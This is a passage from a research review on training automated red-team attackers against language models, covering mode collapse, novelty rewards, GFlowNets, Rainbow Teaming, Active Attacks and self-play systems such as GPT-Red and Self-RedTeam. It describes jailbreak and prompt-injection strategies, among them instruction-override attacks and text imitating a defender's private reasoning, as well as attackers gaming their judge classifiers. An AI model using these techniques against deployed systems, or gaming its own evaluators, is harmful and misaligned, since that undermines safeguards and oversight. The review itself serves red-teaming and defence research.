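The success rate of attacks outside the dominant pattern bears most directly on blind spots. It helps reveal *mode collapse*, in which an attacker narrows to a few kinds of attack while others would still work. A low ADR alone does not show mode collapse, because if a target had become resistant to every attack except one, an efficient attacker would concentrate on that one, and its ADR would fall without any loss of coverage. Other attacks did still work in Tava's second study, where those with a less common opening made up at most a fifth of late attacks in the first two versions, yet about half of them succeeded.

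The attackers gained little by concentrating on one opening. If each had stopped using its most common four-word opening, and its other attacks had continued to succeed at the same rate, the share of successful attacks would have fallen by about 9 percentage points with the co-trained defender and 11 with the frozen one. More than 80% of the tests could then have been used for something else.

GRPO scores each attack relative to its group's average, which explains the attackers' behaviour. An attack that succeeds 52% of the time in a group averaging 60% has an expected advantage of about −0.16. Tava observed similar values with the co-trained defender, where attacks without the dominant opening had average advantages between −0.12 and −0.18 in rounds 17 to 21. Training was discouraging attacks that still found failures about half the time because others found them slightly more often.

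These neglected attacks were not yet a blind spot. With the co-trained defender, roughly 180 to 260 attacks in each late round still began differently, and a red team reading the transcripts would have found many failures among them. But the same pressure could create a blind spot by eliminating attacks that were rare to begin with before they produced a recorded success. Tava's figure is an average over everything the attacker still wrote, so it can't be used to tell how many such attacks there were.

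A shared opening is also an imperfect sign of a shared failure mode. Two attacks can begin with the same four words but exploit different weaknesses, or begin differently and use much the same story. With the co-trained defender, the dominant opening appeared in 83% to 88% of attacks from late in training, while hypothetical framing made up only 57% to 62% of the attacks on the separate set of goals. Someone would have to read the attacks to count the distinct weaknesses they exploited, and neither study included such a review.

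Only part of the fall in ADR comes from longer attacks, which the encoder tends to place closer together regardless of their content. Average attack length grew by 40% to 90% in the second study. Comparing only attacks of similar length raised the final ADR from 0.552 to 0.68 with the co-trained defender, from 0.519 to 0.57 with the frozen one, and from 0.705 to 0.84 at the lower learning rate. In the first study, the same adjustment raised the final values to between 0.68 and 0.72.

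A measure based on wording did not fall. Attacks on the same goal shared very few three-word sequences either before or after training, so the attackers were not copying whole attacks word for word. This does not contradict the fall in ADR, because attacks can repeat an idea in new words, as the crime novels did in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment.

A more serious uncertainty is that one classifier judged every attack in both studies, and nobody checked its decisions. If it too often recorded a failure when the defender answered a hypothetical question, the attackers may have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes as well as the defender's weaknesses. The success rate of the neglected attacks is uncertain for the same reason. Both studies also used fairly small open-weight models and single-message attacks, so their figures may not apply to larger attackers that adapt during a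 conversation.

### Supplying variety through the instructions

An attacker's attacks stay more varied when its instructions require variety. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker at NVIDIA with GRPO. Before training, a larger model listed specific examples of each harmful goal and ways to disguise a request. The researchers combined these into 36,220 training instructions, each pairing an example for the attacker to seek with a suggested way to disguise the request.

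On new instructions for familiar goals, the share of successful attacks rose from 34% to 85%. The trained attackers' successful attacks were, on average, only slightly less varied than the untrained model's. More successful trained attackers also tended to be more varied, whereas Perez and colleagues observed a trade-off between success and variety.

These results are not directly comparable with Tava's. Tava's attackers wrote repeatedly from the same instructions for each goal, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues changed the example and the suggested disguise in the instructions, which produced much of the variety in their attacks. When they trained an attacker on a single goal, with a simple automatic detector as the judge, its attacks were less complex and more often exploited flaws in the detector. For a malware goal, the attacker learned to ask for a vaguely described security script,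 because the detector counted almost any code as a success.

The gains were smaller on goals withheld from training, where the attacker that did best on the training goals raised its success rate from 21% to 29%, and another reached 38%. On some of the withheld goals, the success rate peaked early in training and then fell, which suggests that the attacker was becoming too specialised in the goals it was trained on.

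Varied instructions let a red team decide how to divide its tests, and training cannot easily undo that decision if the attacker follows the instructions. But the attacker then depends on the list of examples and disguises. For some of the unfamiliar goals, the larger model changed the details so much when writing the instructions that neither the trained nor the untrained attacker had any recorded successes.

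## Rewarding attackers for variety

Tava's attackers gradually abandoned attacks that still worked about half the time, because their reward depended only on success. An obvious remedy is to reward variety as well, but this always requires a rule for deciding when two attacks are different. An attacker can learn to satisfy that rule without finding a new weakness, much as it can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

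### What counts as a different attack

Suppose a chatbot has to keep a code word secret. One attack asks for a chapter of a novel in which a guard lets the word slip, another for a documentary script about a careless watchman, and a third for a training exercise for receptionists. Whether these attacks are varied depends on the measure:

| What has to differ | How researchers usually check | The three attacks |
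|---|---|---|
| Words | Self-BLEU, or shared three-word sequences | Different |
| Overall meaning | Distance between embeddings | Somewhat different |
| Topic | Type of harm requested | Same |
| Strategy | A label such as "fiction" or "claim of authority" | Same |
| Underlying weakness | Whether fixing one attack also stops the others | Probably the same |

Only the last row corresponds to a failure mode, and it is the hardest to check. Most studies use the distance between *embeddings* (numerical representations of meaning, like those Tava used), usually calculated as one minus the cosine similarity.

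An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a shared topic adds 0.5 to the similarity of two attacks, a shared setting 0.4, and a shared strategy 0.1. The novel and the documentary have the same topic and strategy, so their similarity is 0.6 and their distance is 0.4. A fourth attack drops the fiction and claims to come from the guard's supervisor. It shares the novel's topic and setting but uses a new strategy, so its distance from the novel is only 0.1. A reward based on distance would give four times as much credit for moving the old story to a new setting as for trying a new strategy.

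Real encoders do not divide meaning so neatly, but Bullwinkel and colleagues' entropy bonus likewise increased distance without changing strategy much. Tava's Attack Diversity Retention uses the same kind of distance, so it cannot distinguish new strategies from new settings either.

### Novelty rewards

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) added a reward for variety to an attacker that had no ready-made classifier for recognising failures. They argue that if a red team already has a reliable one, the developer can use it to filter the target's replies, and red-teaming adds little. Their method therefore builds the classifier first.

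The method begins by sampling a large amount of text from the target and grouping it by the target's internal activity. Drawing equally from each group makes rare kinds of text more likely to be included. People then decide what counts as a failure and label the sample, and five classifiers learn from the labels. Finally, reinforcement learning trains an attacker, rewarding it for both the classifiers' confidence that the reply is harmful and the distance between the prompts in each batch, measured with the target's embeddings.

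The first experiment tested GPT-2-xl, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, for toxic text. An existing toxicity classifier, used in place of the human labellers, flagged less than 1% of the text the model produced unprompted, but 31% of the text it produced in response to the trained attackers' prompts. Without the variety reward, the attacker wrote prompts consisting almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them drew a toxic reply. The attacker therefore needed the variety reward to find any toxic replies, not just to find a wider range of them.

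The second experiment targeted a version of GPT-3 and counted false statements as failures. Contractors labelled 20,000 of the model's statements according to common knowledge, marking 60% as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither. A classifier trained on these labels labelled 30% of the original sample as false, compared with 74% of the replies to the trained attackers. When Casper and colleagues removed the variety reward, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

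With the reward, the attackers still wrote mainly about Republicans, Democrats, Barack Obama and Russia. These topics were almost absent from the statements labelled false, so the search had moved beyond the judge's training examples. It is less clear that the attackers had found new falsehoods, because the judge correctly labelled only 44% of the false statements in its validation data, and many of the replies printed in the paper are too garbled to be true or false.

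A judge trained on an existing collection of true and false claims did worse. It classified 95% of the replies as false, but most were abusive or violent text that made no factual claim. The variety reward did not prevent the attacker from exploiting the judge.

Casper and colleagues compared prompts only within a batch, so an attacker could return to an old idea in a later one. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, instead compared each new prompt with everything the attacker had written during training. Their attacker maximises the average of

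r(x) − λ_E log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x),

minus the usual KL penalty. Here r(x) is the judge's score for the target's reply, and −log π(x) is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write. B₁ is minus the prompt's Self-BLEU score against earlier prompts, and B₂ is minus the sum of its cosine similarities to them. The λs set the weight of each bonus. The entropy bonus encourages randomness but takes no account of what the attacker has already tried, whereas B₁ and B₂ fall when it repeats itself.

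The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. Against another GPT-2 model continuing film reviews, the attacker trained with novelty rewards drew about as many toxic replies as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were more varied. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it drew more toxic replies and its prompts were again more varied. Raising the KL penalty made prompts more varied but less effective. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, fell well short of the novelty rewards. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased the distance between the prompts' embeddings but did not reduce the overlap in their wording.

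Hong and colleagues also report an advantage over Casper and colleagues' method. But they describe that method as rewarding varied replies from the target, while the original paper describes rewarding varied prompts, so the comparison may be weak evidence about the original method.

The most striking result came from Llama 2 7B Chat, which had given no toxic replies to a standard set of prompts. The attacker found 196 prompts whose replies the judge scored as toxic. However, the four examples in the main text are all confused refusals. In one, the model declines to describe playing college football because it is not "a valid or safe sport". In another, it answers a question about what children can do for their parents by saying that children cannot provide any support. These are real faults, but they look like the same problem repeated across four topics, and few readers would call them hate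 speech.

A novelty reward can also become less effective as the record of old prompts grows. Suppose the record holds 1,000 prompts, and the reward falls as a new prompt's total similarity to them rises. A near-copy of one old prompt, with a similarity of 0.99 to that prompt and 0.2 to each of the others, has a total of about 200.8, compared with 200 for a new prompt with a similarity of 0.2 to all of them. But a new prompt with a similarity of 0.21 to all of them has a total of 210, so it receives a lower reward than the near-copy. This may help explain why *DiveR-CT* (2024), which proposes another way of rewarding variety, reports that history-based rewards for new meanings encourage variety at first but less so as training continues.

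### Choosing goals first and comparing styles

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing each attack only with the most similar earlier attack in a short sequence. The method, developed at OpenAI, also gives the attacker its goals instead of letting it choose them. A language model first lists thousands of specific goals, each with a yes-or-no question for checking whether the target's reply meets it. During training, the attacker makes five attempts at each goal, seeing its earlier attempts and whether they worked.

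The reward multiplies several scores, so a very low score on one pulls down the whole:

R = R_success × R_example × R_variety × R_length.

R_example applies only to the first attempt and is higher when the attack is close to a sample attack for that goal. Since the samples vary, this discourages the attacker from using the same text for every goal. R_variety applies to later attempts and equals one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. R_length penalises long attacks because attackers had been adding arbitrary text, which was an easy way to make attacks look different.

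Attacks with different goals could still be similar. Beutel and colleagues give the example of two attacks that request a satirical opinion piece, one aimed at protesters and the other at transgender people. To discourage such repetition, they estimate which directions in the embedding represent the goals, remove those directions, and calculate R_variety from what remains, which they call style.

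They tested GPT-4 Turbo, then a current OpenAI model, and trained each kind of attacker three times. The table gives averages over ten attempts per goal. Higher variety scores mean more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Variety overall | Variety of style | Replies flagged as harmful | Replies meeting the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% | not reported |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
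| Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Separate goals, one attempt in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Five attempts, overall variety | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| Five attempts, variety of style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

Rewarding variety of style made the attacks score much higher on style variety but moderately less successful. The last column is less encouraging because the attackers largely ignored their assigned goals and sought any reply that OpenAI's general moderation classifier would flag, since half of their success score came from that classifier. The replies therefore did not contain as many different harms as the thousands of goals in the instructions. Beutel and colleagues also read the attacks and found that those from the attacker with novelty rewards looked fairly uniform despite their seemingly high variety scores.

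Prompt injection gave clearer evidence of varied outcomes, because attacks were judged only by whether they achieved their assigned goals. These goals included making the target insert a link, repeat a phrase or answer an irrelevant question. The three trained attackers succeeded in 32% to 42% of attempts, compared with 2% without training, so they caused many kinds of unwanted behaviour.

Their methods varied less. In the published examples, the attacker rewarded for style starts by politely asking the target to begin its reply with the unwanted text. By the tenth attempt, it makes much the same request in slang and ends with a cheerful remark. The code-word example suggests why removing the goal from the embedding is not enough. With the topic removed, the distance to a new setting is 0.8 and the distance to a new strategy is 0.2, so the reward still favours the new setting by four to one.

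### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another approach is to train the attacker as a *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward instead of maximizing reward. An attack with half the reward of the best one should then appear half as often, instead of disappearing.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, applied this to attacker models. They define the reward for a prompt x as

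R(x) = exp(L(x)/β) · p_ref(x)^(1/γ),

where L(x) is the average logarithm of the judge's toxicity score over several replies, and p_ref(x) is the probability that the untrained attacker would write x. The constant β controls how strongly the reward favours toxic replies, and γ controls how strongly it favours natural text.

The attacker learns by minimising the *trajectory-balance loss*,

ℓ(x) = (log[Z · π(x) / R(x)])².

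Here π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes the prompt x, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. This sequence of tokens is the "trajectory". Z is a single learned number that estimates the total reward of all possible prompts, which are too numerous to sum over directly. The loss is zero when π(x) = R(x)/Z, meaning that the attacker writes the prompt with probability proportional to its reward. Squaring the logarithm penalises probabilities that are too high or too low.

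Suppose only three prompts exist, with rewards of 2, 1 and 1, so Z should be 4. The ideal attacker writes them 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. If the attacker being trained currently writes them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, the ratio inside the logarithm is 1.6 for the first prompt and 0.4 for each of the others. Training makes the first prompt rarer and the others more common. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead push the first prompt towards 100%.

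The loss also works on prompts from outside the attacker's current policy, so training can replay old successes and learn from prompts sampled at unusual temperatures. This helps the attacker retain rare successes.

But sampling in proportion to reward does not by itself make the attacker less selective. If γ = 1, the ideal GFlowNet attacker has the same formula as the ideal attacker under a KL penalty, except that it uses the logarithm of the judge's score instead of the score itself. At β = 0.1, an attack that always scores 0.9 should appear about 58 times as often as an equally natural one that always scores 0.6. Any gain in variety over reinforcement learning with a KL penalty must come from training that gets closer to the ideal.

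Lee and colleagues found it hard to choose β and γ, and their GFlowNet attackers drew far fewer toxic replies from safety-trained targets. They therefore added a smoothing stage. They collected every prompt from training that passed thresholds for toxicity and naturalness, then retrained the original attacker to imitate these prompts, giving each one equal weight. With Llama 2 7B Chat as the target, this stage took two hours, after almost 42 hours of GFlowNet training.

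The table shows the share of 1,024 prompts that drew a toxic reply, averaged over five runs. All the attackers were trained against Google's Gemma 2B.

| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 98% | 91% on one model, 0% on the rest |
| Novelty rewards | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 12% | 4% to 44% |
| GFlowNet with smoothing | 85% | 23% to 77% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt failed on nine of the ten other models. The smoothed attacker's prompts worked much more widely. This is good evidence that they did not all depend on a quirk of Gemma 2B, but it does not establish how many weaknesses they exploited, because attacks would also transfer if they all exploited one weakness that the models share.

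Lee and colleagues also found no toxic replies from Llama 2 7B Chat with their version of the novelty rewards, whereas Hong and colleagues had counted 196. The teams used different judges, and Lee and colleagues' judge, the safety classifier Llama Guard, may not have counted confused refusals as toxic. Differences in training could also explain the result.

Smoothing is limited because it gives equal weight to each collected prompt rather than each strategy. If 900 of 1,000 prompts are paraphrases of one request, the retrained attacker will mostly write that request. Yun and colleagues, whose method builds on GFlowNets, show three prompts from a plain GFlowNet attacker that all ask how to find where somebody lives.

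The loss also applies only to prompts that training has sampled. It can restore the balance between two known attacks but doesn't particularly encourage the attacker to look for a third, which *DiveR-CT* describes as a chicken-and-egg problem.

Noise in the judge's scores makes training harder still. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) report that unstable rewards speed up mode collapse in GFlowNet attackers. Their method compares prompts in pairs, so it doesn't need to estimate Z. If two prompts both appear in the right proportion, then π(x₁)/π(x₂) = R(x₁)/R(x₂), and Z cancels out. The method also masks unreliable rewards and discourages gibberish. They report more stable training and more varied attacks, but the ideal distribution is unchanged, so it still favors high-scoring attacks.

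### A grid of attacks

An archive preserves weaker kinds of attack by not making them compete with stronger ones. The archive in *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) is a grid with ten categories of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The method is a form of *quality-diversity search*, which looks for the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall.

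Each step picks a random prompt from the archive and a destination cell, favoring cells whose current prompts work poorly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk, then its style. If the wording is still too close to the original, the search discards the result. Otherwise, the target answers the new prompt, and a judge compares that answer with the target's answer to the cell's current prompt. The cell keeps the prompt that led to the more harmful answer.

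This design forces the search to visit every cell. The program picks a cell before the rewriting model writes a prompt, so the model cannot keep returning to the same style, and a strong role-play attack cannot displace a weaker attack based on misspelling. After 2,000 steps, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the archived prompts for Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct drew unsafe replies. The figure was 98% for two less guarded models.

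The same design limits the search to the styles listed in the grid, because no step calls for any other. If the rewriting model happened to produce an unlisted style, the prompt would have to go in a cell labeled for a different one, where a slightly more effective prompt could later replace it. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed the categories in advance and suggest that future versions might identify them automatically.

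A full grid can also contain less variety than it appears to. Without the check on wording, almost identical prompts spread across the cells. Success rose from 92% to 99%, but the archive's Self-BLEU score, which measures how similar the prompts are to one another, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Samvelyan and colleagues note that such a prompt may reveal a weakness that cuts across categories, but many cells then show the same weakness.

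The check compares only the wording of a prompt with that of its immediate parent. Nothing confirms that a prompt uses its cell's style, because the search assigns the style label in advance and the judge evaluates only the replies. In the code-word example, a rewritten prompt could keep its fictional frame, add a few misspellings and still count as a new style.

The evidence on risks is stronger, because the team tested the prompts against specific harmful behaviours. They wrote 1,000 prompts for 100 behaviours in a public benchmark and collected four replies from the target to each prompt. Llama Guard recorded at least one success for 41 behaviours, compared with 11 for PAIR, a method that refines attacks on one behaviour at a time, even though PAIR had twice as many prompts. The benchmark's own classifier recorded successes for only seven behaviours with the grid and one with PAIR. The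 grid covered more behaviours than PAIR under both classifiers, but the counts differ too much to establish how many it reached.

### A variety reward on unfamiliar goals

Padmakumar and colleagues tested whether a variety reward would help their general-purpose attacker with goals it had not trained on, which is close to what a red team needs to find unfamiliar failures. They first collected attacks from the untrained model, then gave the trained attacker extra reward for attacks that were, on average, less similar to those in the collection.

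In one comparison by Padmakumar and colleagues, adding a reward for variety slightly lowered the attacker's success rate on familiar goals but raised it on unfamiliar ones. The successful attacks also differed more from one another than the untrained model's did. But training collapsed when the variety reward was added to the settings that had worked best without it, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. A smaller variety reward might have avoided the collapse, but the researchers weighted success and variety equally and lacked the computing power to try other weights.

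The improvement on unfamiliar goals is better evidence of wider ability than a variety score, because separate detectors checked whether the target had shown the unwanted behaviour. But the researchers did not notice any new features when they read the attacks. This may be because the reward measures an attack's distance from the untrained model's attacks, not from the attacker's other recent ones. An attacker could earn the reward by repeating a single attack that the untrained model would not have written. The extra reward may therefore have helped by moving the attacker away from its old patterns, without giving it many new strategies.

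### Fixing one set of attacks and trying another

Retraining a target model on one method's attacks and then testing it with another method's attacks comes closest to measuring how varied the underlying weaknesses are. If the second method's attacks still work, the first method probably missed a weakness.

Lee and colleagues trained six copies of Gemma 2B to refuse attacks, each using 1,024 prompts from a different method. The copy trained on the smoothed GFlowNet's prompts resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers best, while none of the other copies withstood the smoothed GFlowNet. This asymmetry is hard to explain by wording alone, and is the strongest sign among these experiments that the smoothed GFlowNet had found weaknesses the other methods missed. The retrained model did about as well as before on six general tests, but those tests do not measure whether it had begun refusing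 harmless requests.

Yun and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 with four newer open-weight targets. Before retraining, the targets resisted an average of 40% of attacks from a range of methods. Training on attacks from ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 81.5%, and training on attacks found with novelty rewards raised it to 82.9%. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so the novelty rewards had little measurable effect on what the targets learned to resist. Training on GFlowNet attacks, here without smoothing, raised resistance to 91.0%.

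This kind of test works only if the second set of attacks differs enough from the first. Samvelyan and colleagues retrained Llama 2 7B Chat on twelve archives and tested it on three others from the same procedure. The success rate of those attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%, but the model still had weaknesses within the same 100 cells. When they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded.

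## Changing the target during the search

Repairing one set of failures often leaves others in place, as Samvelyan and colleagues' second search showed. Researchers can use this by repairing the target during the search. Attacks that no longer work then earn no reward, so the attacker has to look for different ones.

The formula for an ideal attacker under a KL penalty shows how strong this push can be. Suppose the untrained attacker writes two attacks equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 40%. At β = 0.1, the ideal attacker writes the better attack e⁵, or about 148, times as often as the other. If a repair cuts the better attack's success rate to 2%, the ideal attacker then writes the other about 45 times as often.

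A real attacker has to shift to the better attack from the ones it currently favors. In a batch of 128 attacks, it would write the neglected one less than once on average, so it might take a long time to learn that this attack now works better. This is a reason to return to the untrained attacker after each repair.

### Active Attacks

The method that Yun and colleagues call Active Attacks combines repairs with resets:

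1. An attacker trains against the target, with a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, as the judge. Every prompt that scores above a threshold goes into a permanent collection.
2. After 1,000 training steps, the target receives each collected prompt with an instruction to refuse it. Fine-tuning on the resulting refusals teaches the target to refuse these prompts without the instruction.
3. The attacker returns to its original state and loses its memory of past attacks.
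4. The fresh attacker trains against the repaired target. The whole procedure has five rounds of attack, with four repairs between them.
5. At the end, a final attacker learns to imitate the prompts collected in all five rounds.

The pooling in the last step is necessary because each attacker specialises in the weaknesses that remain in its round. The collection also keeps growing, so each repair covers both earlier and new failures.

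The attacker and target had 1.5 billion parameters each. Training the attackers took 22 hours 34 minutes, and the repairs added 1 hour 18 minutes, or 5.76%. The variety of the attacks rose with each round and levelled off after five rounds. Either few weaknesses were left by then, or this attacker could not find the rest.

### Trying each attacker on the other's repairs

Yun and colleagues compared Active Attacks with a GFlowNet attacker that had the same training objective and the same number of tests, but no repairs or resets. For each method, they fine-tuned a copy of the target to refuse 1,024 of that method's prompts. They then tested each copy against the other method's attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

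| Target | GFlowNet, on the original target | Active Attacks, on the original target | Active Attacks, on the copy trained against GFlowNet | GFlowNet, on the copy trained against Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 90.7% | 77.4% | 31.28% | 0.07% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.6% | 85.6% | 23.80% | 0.00% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.3% | 94.0% | 26.17% | 0.65% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.6% | 98.0% | 31.32% | 0.26% |

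Active Attacks had the lower success rate on all four original targets, so a red team that chose its attacker by success rate would have picked the other method, whose repairs left more vulnerabilities unfixed.

Unlike a diversity score, this cross-attack test doesn't reward an attacker for moving an old story to a new setting if the repair already covers it. If the two attackers merely tended to produce different attacks, each should get past repairs based on the other's attacks, but only Active Attacks did so to any extent.

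Yun and colleagues also found a diversity score misleading. Attackers trained with novelty rewards or a plain GFlowNet produced prompts with fairly high cosine distances between them, yet most of the prompts fell into one category of harm. The team therefore added a measure of how often two prompts fall into different categories, and Active Attacks scored much better on it. But this measure counts only topics of harm, so an attacker could cover every topic with one strategy and still score well.

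The paper's headline figure, an improvement of more than 400 times, comes from dividing 31.28% by 0.07%. If each run tried 1,024 attacks, 0.07% is about two successes in three runs, so the ratio could easily have been half or double that. The difference of 24 to 31 percentage points is more informative, but it also varied between runs. For Gemma, the reported average and standard deviation are possible only if almost no attacks got through in two runs and about 79% did in the third. In those two runs, the plain GFlowNet's prompts were enough to protect against nearly all the attacks that Active Attacks had found.

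Excessive refusal could also explain part of the result. A target that refused every request would block every attack, so the method that trained it would seem to have covered every weakness. The repairs consisted only of refusals and included no harmless requests for the target to answer. Six general benchmarks showed no loss of ability, but they do not test whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. The attacks published as successful include a question about how doctors treat tetanus and a request for a US senator's phone number, which the target answered by pointing to the senator's official website. These look like mistakes by the judge, and repairs based on them would teach the target to refuse reasonable questions.

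The later attackers trained on altered copies of the target, so their attacks may not work on the original. Most of the pooled attacks did, as the table shows, but the averages combine early and late rounds. If a repair makes the target refuse everything about a certain topic, it also keeps later attackers from finding a different flaw that involves the same topic, although the original target still has it.

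The experiment was also small. Prompts had at most 20 tokens and replies at most 30, which rules out elaborate stories and attacks that build up over a conversation. The cross-attack results all depend on one judge, since Yun and colleagues report only success rates and cosine distances for a different classifier. Some evidence suggests that the weaknesses were not limited to small models. After training on prompts found on the 1.5-billion-parameter target, nine larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, resisted 97% to 99% of attacks, but those test attacks also came from searches of the small target.

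### GPT-Red and its defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red also faces targets that change during the search, but it trains against many of them. Wallace and colleagues initialized it from GPT-5.5 and used OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5 as its defenders. This is a form of *self-play*, in which opposing models improve by training against each other.

The team built the exercises from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its ordinary models, such as searching the web, reading e-mail and writing code. At some point in the task, GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few unprivileged files. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it can't earn the reward by refusing to do anything. Some exercises involve images or attempts to obtain forbidden advice, but GPT-Red has had less training on these.

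In preliminary runs with a single defender, attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Training only the attacker made collapse more likely and also made the attacker worse against unfamiliar defenders. Wallace and colleagues give no numbers for these findings, so readers cannot tell how often the attackers collapsed or how much variety they lost.

They do plot results for two other experiments. In the first, on instruction-following tasks, they tested attackers saved at different stages of training against defenders saved at different stages. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking every version of the defender, including early ones, so the attackers had not simply swapped old skills for new ones. In the second, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine defenders. Many attacks that had worked on one defender were much less successful against the other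 eight, which suggests that GPT-Red had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

However, all nine defenders were frozen, so this is evidence for using several targets, but not for changing them. It also doesn't show how well GPT-Red covered any one defender, because an attacker that found a single, different trick for each would produce much the same result.

Early in self-play, attackers mostly told the defender to disregard its previous instructions. More complex attacks emerged later, including text that imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats it as its own. GPT-5.1, whose safety training did not include self-play, resisted only 5.2% of attacks in this style, so the longer search had found a serious failure mode that earlier training had not fixed. GPT-5.6, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%. This improvement shows that the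 repair worked, but because GPT-Red also wrote the test attacks, it doesn't show what GPT-Red still misses.

### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, a method by Liu and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender, and the defender changes continuously. The attacker rewrites a given request, which is harmful half the time and harmless otherwise. It can win by getting a harmful reply or by making the defender refuse a harmless request. Another reward encourages it to keep the original request's intent.

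The researchers had GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rare ones, was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 in self-play, which is still a modest spread for a list of 35. These results are better evidence of varied strategies than the 17.8% gain in semantic diversity, because rewording an old tactic should not change its label.

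The changing defender was not enough by itself to produce varied attacks. The attacker normally reasons in private before writing. When the researchers removed this step, self-play produced the least varied attacks of any setup, including the one with a fixed defender.

How well the resulting defenders resist attacks is a more practical test of coverage. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks, adding ordinary conversations to both so that the models stayed useful. All five models failed less often with self-play on adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, which had also supplied the original requests. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model failed on 37.2% of these prompts after self-play and 50.5% after training on the fixed set. On "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, self-play gave no improvement for four of the five models (the same Qwen model failed on 10.6%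 after self-play and 10.4% after training on the fixed set). Without the added conversations, self-play helped all three Qwen models with those jailbreaks, so the limit may come partly from how well the defender learned and not only from which attacks the attacker found.

Liu and colleagues prove that if self-play reached an equilibrium, a point at which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, no failures would remain. The defender can always score at least zero by refusing. If some prompt still drew a harmful reply, which scores below zero, the attacker would switch to it and push the defender's score below zero, so this could not be an equilibrium.

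The proof assumes the attacker can switch to any prompt that works. A real attacker that has stopped writing certain kinds of prompt cannot switch to them, so training may converge while those failures remain. "Harmful" here means whatever the judge scores as harmful.

*DACE* (2026) describes this gap between theory and practice, in which attackers collapse to a few rewarding strategies and defenders forget how to resist earlier attacks. Forgetting matters because an attacker can alternate between a few old attacks, each of which starts working again while the defender learns to stop another. *DACE* measures forgetting as the average rise in the success rate of old attacks. It proposes rewarding the attacker for using different strategies and continuing to show the defender old attacks from a pool. Active Attacks guards against forgetting more simply, by using the whole collection of attacks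 in every repair.

### Why some attackers still narrowed

Changing the defender has not always preserved variety:

| Method | Repairs to the defender | Attacker after each repair | Effect on variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Attacks | Four, each of 200 large training steps | Starts afresh | More categories of harm than without repairs |
| Self-RedTeam | Continuous | Carries on | 4.6 effective tactics, against 1.9 with a fixed defender |
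| Tava's co-training | Twelve, each of about 12 small training steps | Carries on | Narrowing came about six attacker updates later |
| AdvGRPO | In alternation with the attacker | Carries on, having trained beforehand | A few framings dominated |

The methods differ most obviously in how thoroughly they repaired the defender. Each repair used about 205,000 training examples in Active Attacks, counting repeats, and at most 96 in Tava's experiment. Tava's defender learned to prefer a refusal on nearly all its training examples, but 57% to 65% of new attacks still succeeded late in training, about the same as with a frozen defender. The old attacks were still rewarded, so training did little to move the attacker away from them.

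Thorough repair is not enough on its own to broaden the attacks, because the AdvGRPO defender of Bullwinkel and colleagues became much safer while its attacker remained narrow. That attacker had already trained against a fixed model before co-training began, and may have kept the framings it learned there. A reset would have removed them, but it can also weaken the defender's training. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started with an untrained attacker, the defender learned to block its weak attacks and ended up less safe. Its average failure rate on "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks was 29.4%, compared with 22.9% when the attacker had trained beforehand, though results varied between runs. The fresh attackers in Active Attacks faced small models that were easy to break. Against a well-defended target, a fresh attacker might find nothing to learn from.

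Resets alone might also explain some of the success of Active Attacks. Tava's three earlier runs differed from one another, which suggests that pooling several attackers can add variety by itself. Yun and colleagues compared five pooled attackers with one that trained throughout. A fairer test of the repairs would compare Active Attacks with a pool of five fresh attackers, all trained against the original target.

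The number of defenders probably matters, but its effect is harder to judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues also suggest a varied pool of defenders as a remedy. In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), another self-play method, an attacker trained against several models succeeded more often on all three test models than one trained against a single model. But this is a gain in success, not variety, and Self-RedTeam kept a fair amount of variety with only one defender.

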